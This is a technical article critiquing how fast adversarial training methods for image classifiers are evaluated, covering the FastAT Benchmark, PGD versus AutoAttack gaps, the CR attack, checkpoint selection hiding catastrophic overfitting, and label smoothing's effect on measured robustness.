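Readers can't reliably tell from an average and a standard deviation how many runs failed. The simplest fix is to list every run's result, which takes three or five numbers per method. A paper with too many methods for that can report how many runs collapsed and the average of the others. "Two of four runs collapsed, and the others averaged 50.7%" is much more useful than an overall average of 29.1%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* does part of this by reporting how many of three runs were stable.

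Pan counts a run as collapsed if its accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while its FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. This definition would not count the constant classifiers on SVHN, which were just as useless, because their robust accuracy was 18.5%. Listing every run avoids relying on a definition of collapse.

Evaluators should also report whether they tested the final network or the best one saved during training. When De Jorge and colleagues trained networks with N-FGSM on a longer schedule, the final networks averaged 36.56% robust accuracy and the best ones 48.48%. This 12-point gap was more than 40 times the standard deviation between seeds, and it came from robust overfitting without any collapse. The choice matters even more for methods that do collapse, such as plain FGSM.

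Testing only the best network can hide a collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one version of its method collapsed on CIFAR-100 after the selected network had been saved. Without that note, a reader would see an ordinary robust accuracy and might use the same recipe for a longer run, unaware that it could collapse.

Saving the best network doesn't always protect against a collapse either. In Pan's run with seed 1, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images was still 59.2% at the end of training, while accuracy under PGD-50 on the test images was 25.6%. Pan attributes the gap to the network having memorised the held-out images' distribution. But the two measurements also used different numbers of attack steps, so the shorter attack may account for some of the gap. Running PGD-50 on the held-out images would separate the two explanations.

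## Twenty fast training methods compared in 2026

Most papers on fast adversarial training use their own network, training schedule and attack settings, so a gap between two published figures may have little to do with the training methods. Pan and Yao tried to remove these differences with their FastAT Benchmark, released in April 2026. They rewrote more than twenty methods in a single codebase and trained them all the same way.

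Pan and Yao used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. They trained each network for 100 epochs in batches of 128, without extra or synthetic images, and ran every method with seeds 0, 1 and 2. During training, they measured PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) and kept the highest-scoring version of the network. They then tested that version with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and a newer attack called CR.

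The paper doesn't give PGD's step size, number of restarts, or perturbation budget. The budget is presumably 8/255, since the CIFAR-10 results are in the usual range for it. Without the number of restarts, readers can't tell whether the paper's PGD-50 is as strong as PGD-50-10.

Pan and Yao helped develop some of the methods they compare, including the training method LIET, three variants of FGSM-UAP, and the CR attack. Nothing in the results suggests that they favoured their own methods, and LIET doesn't come first under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But they had to reimplement their competitors' methods, and those results depend on how well Pan and Yao chose the settings.

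### The CR attack

Constraint relaxation (CR) is an attack that Pan, Wu and colleagues designed as a faster alternative to AutoAttack (*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, 2025). It temporarily lets the perturbation exceed the budget, so that a search stuck at a local maximum can move outside the allowed region and re-enter it somewhere else.

It first runs PGD and notes which wrong classes the network finds most likely at the resulting point. It then aims at a few of these classes in turn, each time starting again from the original image. The quantity it raises is the difference between two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class y and one for the target t:

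−log p_y + log p_t = z_t − z_y

This is just the difference between the two logits, so, like the CW loss, it avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy.

The search takes up to 150 steps per target, in five blocks of 30. At a budget of 8/255, the step size is 4/255 in the first block and halves in each later one. The limit on the perturbation is the budget plus the step size for the first 10 steps of each block, or 12/255 in the first block. It then returns to 8/255, except for one step two-thirds of the way through the block, when it drops to the budget minus the step size. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true budget and tests the classifier on that copy, so any success is valid.

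Pan and colleagues ran CR on 105 networks from RobustBench. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, usually by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and on average needed a sixteenth as many backward passes. Loosening the budget accounted for only part of CR's strength as an attack. Without the loosening, measured accuracy on the three most robust CIFAR-10 networks was 0.12 to 0.27 points higher.

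The reported savings are hard to reconcile with the paper's description. On one CIFAR-10 network, 67.55% of the images survived the attack, and each of them should have needed at least 150 backward passes. Those images alone would bring the average over all images to at least 101 passes, but the paper reports an average of 62. The actual runs may have been shorter than the stated maximum.

### From 10 steps to 50, and then AutoAttack

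These are some of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in the last two columns.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 55.05 | 54.28 | 54.17 ± 0.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 55.33 | 54.78 | 54.63 ± 0.25 | 50.10 ± 0.18 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 56.69 | 56.12 | 55.97 ± 0.19 | 49.99 ± 0.15 |
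| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 56.43 | 55.91 | 55.82 ± 0.21 | 49.89 ± 0.08 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 53.57 | 53.02 | 52.87 ± 0.29 | 47.99 ± 0.62 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.64 | 53.13 | 53.07 ± 0.28 | 47.77 ± 0.41 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 48.35 | 46.74 | 46.31 ± 0.10 | 44.33 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 49.15 | 48.38 | 48.27 ± 5.33 | 43.09 ± 5.33 |
| SSAT | 84.80 | 52.40 | 51.70 | 51.46 ± 0.57 | 38.33 ± 1.55 |
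| FGSM | 69.17 | 42.99 | 42.59 | 42.49 ± 0.27 | 37.28 ± 0.30 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 50.74 | 48.89 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 32.46 ± 25.27 |

NuAT penalises changes in the network's output caused by noise in the image, and LIET removes label information during training. FGSM-PGI starts each training attack from gradient information saved earlier in training. ELLE encourages a locally linear loss, and SSAT, by Kim and colleagues, tries several points along the FGSM direction.

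Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points for 19 of the 21 methods in the full CIFAR-10 comparison. The exceptions were PGD training, which lost 2.0 points, and ELLE, which lost 3.6. Most of the drop came between 10 and 20 steps. From 20 steps to 50, every method except ELLE lost less than half a point.

AutoAttack then lowered accuracy by another 2.0 to 6.3 points for every method except SSAT and ELLE, which lost 13.1 and 14.7 points respectively.

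The drop in accuracy from PGD-10 to PGD-50 poorly predicts the further drop under AutoAttack. PGD training lost more than almost any other method between 10 and 50 steps, but it lost the least under AutoAttack. SSAT lost only 0.9 points as the steps increased, so its PGD curve looked as flat as those of the other methods.

### A change of leader

LIET has the highest accuracy under PGD-50, 1.8 points ahead of PGD training with averaged weights. Under AutoAttack, PGD training with averaged weights leads by 0.5 points. Both gaps are large compared with the spread between seeds, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

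Six other fast methods also beat PGD training with averaged weights under PGD-50, one by only 0.01 points, but none did under AutoAttack. The two kinds of PGD training lost 2.0 and 3.7 points from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, while every fast method lost at least 4.4. PGD-50 therefore overstated how well fast training compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10.

LIET still did well for its training time. It trained in 2,605 seconds, compared with 7,027 for PGD with averaged weights, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was half a percentage point lower.

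The reversal is less clear on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, LIET led under PGD-50 by 0.54 points and trailed under AutoAttack by 0.26, but both gaps are small enough to be due to the choice of seeds. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET was slightly ahead under both attacks.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these gaps. Pan and Yao write that they tested every method with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's recent weights. But they list PGD training twice, and only one row has "WA" for weight averaging in its name, so the other presumably lacks it. The row without "WA" scored 44.33% under AutoAttack, 6.2 points below the other. Fifteen of the fast methods scored higher than this weaker baseline, one of them by only 0.01 points. The abstract's claim that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training is therefore much easier to support when the baseline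 is PGD training without weight averaging.

### Two ways for PGD-50 to miss a failure

SSAT and ELLE both scored far lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50, but probably for different reasons.

The standard deviations across SSAT's three runs were only 0.57 and 1.55 points, so PGD-50 must have overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 points in every run. The CR attack gave 38.32%, almost the same as AutoAttack. CR also follows gradients, so the network's gradients were evidently still useful to an attacker. Ordinary PGD was probably weaker because it maximises one overall loss (normally cross-entropy), while CR compares the correct class with one wrong class at a time. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where SSAT went from 23.10% to 18.83%.

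ELLE's standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack suggests that one run failed. Pan and Yao's tables give only averages and standard deviations, so what follows is an inference. If two runs scored the same and the third scored d points less, then the sample standard deviation is

s = d / √3

and the third run is 2d/3 below the average. Applying this to each attack gives:

| Attack | Published | Two runs, inferred | Third run, inferred |
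|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.0 | 3.3 |

The inferred figures for the two good runs look like those of an ordinary fast method. Accuracy drops by about half a point between 10 and 50 steps and by another 5 points under AutoAttack, much like N-FGSM. CR and AutoAttack agree to within about 0.1 points on these runs, as they do for most methods in the benchmark.

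The result doesn't depend much on the two good runs having exactly the same score, because the third run could have scored above 4% under AutoAttack only if another run had scored above 52%, which is higher than any method's average. The choice of standard deviation formula isn't a serious problem either. If Pan and Yao had divided by the full number of runs, the published figures would require one ELLE run to have scored over 61%.

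ELLE's results list 8.82 as the standard deviation of both clean accuracy and PGD-50 accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. If so, the error is more likely in the clean figure, because the PGD-50 figure implies that the two good runs had an accuracy of 52.3%, just below their accuracy under PGD-20. A noticeably larger standard deviation would mean those runs were more accurate after 50 steps than after 20, and a much smaller one would mean an unusually large drop.

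PGD-50 probably gave the third run about 37% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack gave it about 3%. Measured accuracy fell by 5 points between 10 and 20 steps and by another 5 between 20 and 50, so an evaluator looking at this run alone would have seen that the attack hadn't converged. Averaging this run with two healthy ones reduced the total drop from nearly 10 points to 3.6.

CR also missed many errors, leaving this run at about 25%, whereas on SSAT it was as strong as AutoAttack. Gradient masking could explain the difference, since AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients, but Pan and Yao don't report which of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeded.

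### NuAT on a harder dataset

NuAT was second under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100:

| Attack on NuAT, CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 25.37 ± 1.81 |
| PGD-20 | 23.04 ± 0.92 |
| PGD-50 | 21.63 ± 1.70 |
| CR | 17.66 ± 0.42 |
| AutoAttack | 14.41 ± 3.29 |

Accuracy was still falling at 50 steps. NuAT ranked above SSAT under PGD-10, although SSAT was 4.4 points more robust under AutoAttack. NuAT's clean accuracy averaged 52.63% with a standard deviation of 14.39 points, so its three networks were very different.

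CR again missed errors that AutoAttack found. Its small standard deviation means that all three runs scored about 17% or 18% under CR. Under AutoAttack, at least one run must have scored below 13% to produce the published average and standard deviation. The two attacks agreed to within 0.2 points on every other method and dataset except PGD training on CIFAR-100, where CR was 0.6 points stronger, and ELLE on CIFAR-10. CR is therefore a good quick substitute for AutoAttack on healthy networks, but it is less dependable on the networks that most need checking.

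Pan and Yao write that the methods' rankings are broadly similar across datasets, but that some methods do much worse on harder ones. NuAT is the clearest example. It was also last on Tiny ImageNet, with 10.20% under AutoAttack.

Teymourian and colleagues tested more kinds of dataset and network than the benchmark did. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, some gaps between PGD and AutoAttack were even larger. With a PreActResNet-18, N-FGSM scored 18.84% under PGD-10 and 1.90% under AutoAttack, and NuAT scored 25.69% and 10.43%. PGD training with 10 steps dropped only 3.8 points between the two attacks, from 54.47% to 50.70%. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM dropped just 1.1 points with the same network design, so the gap depends on the dataset as well as the training method.

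ELLE was the second-best one-step method on PathMNIST with that network, at 34.60% under AutoAttack. But with the larger WideResNet-28, it scored 18.64% in every run, both on clean images and under every attack, so those networks had evidently come to predict the same class for every image.

### What checkpoint selection hides

Plain FGSM training scored 42.49% under PGD-50 in the benchmark, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.02% for the same method at the end of training. The main difference is probably which version of the network was tested.

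If an FGSM run collapses in the benchmark, selecting by PGD-10 accuracy picks a checkpoint saved before the collapse. The 69.17% clean accuracy supports this explanation, because it is close to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues got when they stopped FGSM training just before a collapse.

The benchmark therefore measures the best network a method produced at any point in training. This is useful to someone who plans to save checkpoints and test them, but less so for showing whether a method prevents catastrophic overfitting, because a method that collapses can still get a decent score.

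Checkpoint selection also makes the runs look more alike. FGSM with a random start scored 48.27 ± 5.33 under PGD-50. If two of its runs were equal, they scored about 51% and the third about 42%. The same calculation for AutoAttack gives 37% for the third run. Plain FGSM has almost exactly the same scores as this third run, which may well have collapsed and been replaced by an early checkpoint. If the final network in that run had scored 0% under PGD-50 and the others 51%, the published result without selection would have been about 34 ± 30.

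Choosing the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy works only when bad networks score poorly under PGD-10. In ELLE's third run, this rule apparently selected a network with 47% accuracy under PGD-10 and 3% under AutoAttack. Even if the run had also produced an early, healthy network like those from plain FGSM training, the rule would not have selected it, because it would have scored about 43% under PGD-10. The rule can therefore favour networks on which PGD-10 fails. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-out images for the leading candidates would be a better safeguard, though it would take more computation.

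### Label smoothing of 0.4

Training labels normally give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves some of this probability to the wrong classes. With a smoothing factor of 0.4, the target for the correct class is about 0.6. Pan and Yao used this factor for all methods and argue that a shared setting can't give any method an advantage.

Earlier experiments cast doubt on that argument. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack from a random start of up to six times the perturbation budget. Without label smoothing, the network had about 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. As they increased the smoothing factor to 0.75, this rose to about 75%, while clean accuracy stayed high. They concluded that PGD was failing and that the network was not robust. The effect was much weaker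 when they trained with a 10-step attack. Smoothing can therefore inflate PGD results far more for one-step training than for multi-step training.

Naseer and colleagues start from the gradient of the training loss with respect to each logit, which is the predicted probability minus the target. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the error is −0.4 with an ordinary label but zero with a smoothed label of 0.6, so training with the smoothed label stops raising that logit. They argue that this flattens the loss surface close to the training images, so an attack starting there has little gradient to follow, although errors remain further out. Their experiment is better evidence than their proof sketch, which assumes that smoothing always makes these gradients smaller. That assumption is false when the network is already very confident. At a probability of 0.9, for example,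 the smoothed label gives the larger error.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, treated label smoothing as a defence. Smoothing keeps the logits small and reduces the difference between the gradients of different classes, which an attack uses to move an image from one class to another. In a linear approximation, a smaller difference means the attacker needs a larger perturbation. This argument is close to the one for logit squeezing and has the same weakness, because the gaps between the logits shrink too. Goibert and Dohmatob claimed that smoothing helps at least against gradient-based attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that smoothing defeated most gradient-based attacks but did not give networks stable robustness.

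Smoothing can also help an attacker. Croce and Hein found networks so confident that the cross-entropy gradient became zero, and smoothing discourages such confidence. Its overall effect on PGD is therefore hard to predict for a particular network.

There are some signs that it made PGD-50 less reliable in the benchmark. The fast methods lost more accuracy under AutoAttack than PGD training did, as Naseer and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The gaps were also larger than in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests. FGSM with a random start lost 5.2 points in the benchmark, compared with 2.3 between PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack in their tests. GradAlign lost 4.9, compared with 3.0.

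This is only weak evidence about smoothing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used ten restarts, and Pan and Yao may have used fewer, which would make their PGD-50 figures higher. The training schedules differed, and the benchmark averaged the weights. The smoothing factor was lower than the 0.75 that produced the most extreme result for Naseer and colleagues, and the benchmark's fast methods generally use much less random noise. Retraining a few of the methods with ordinary labels and repeating both attacks would show how much of the gap comes from smoothing.
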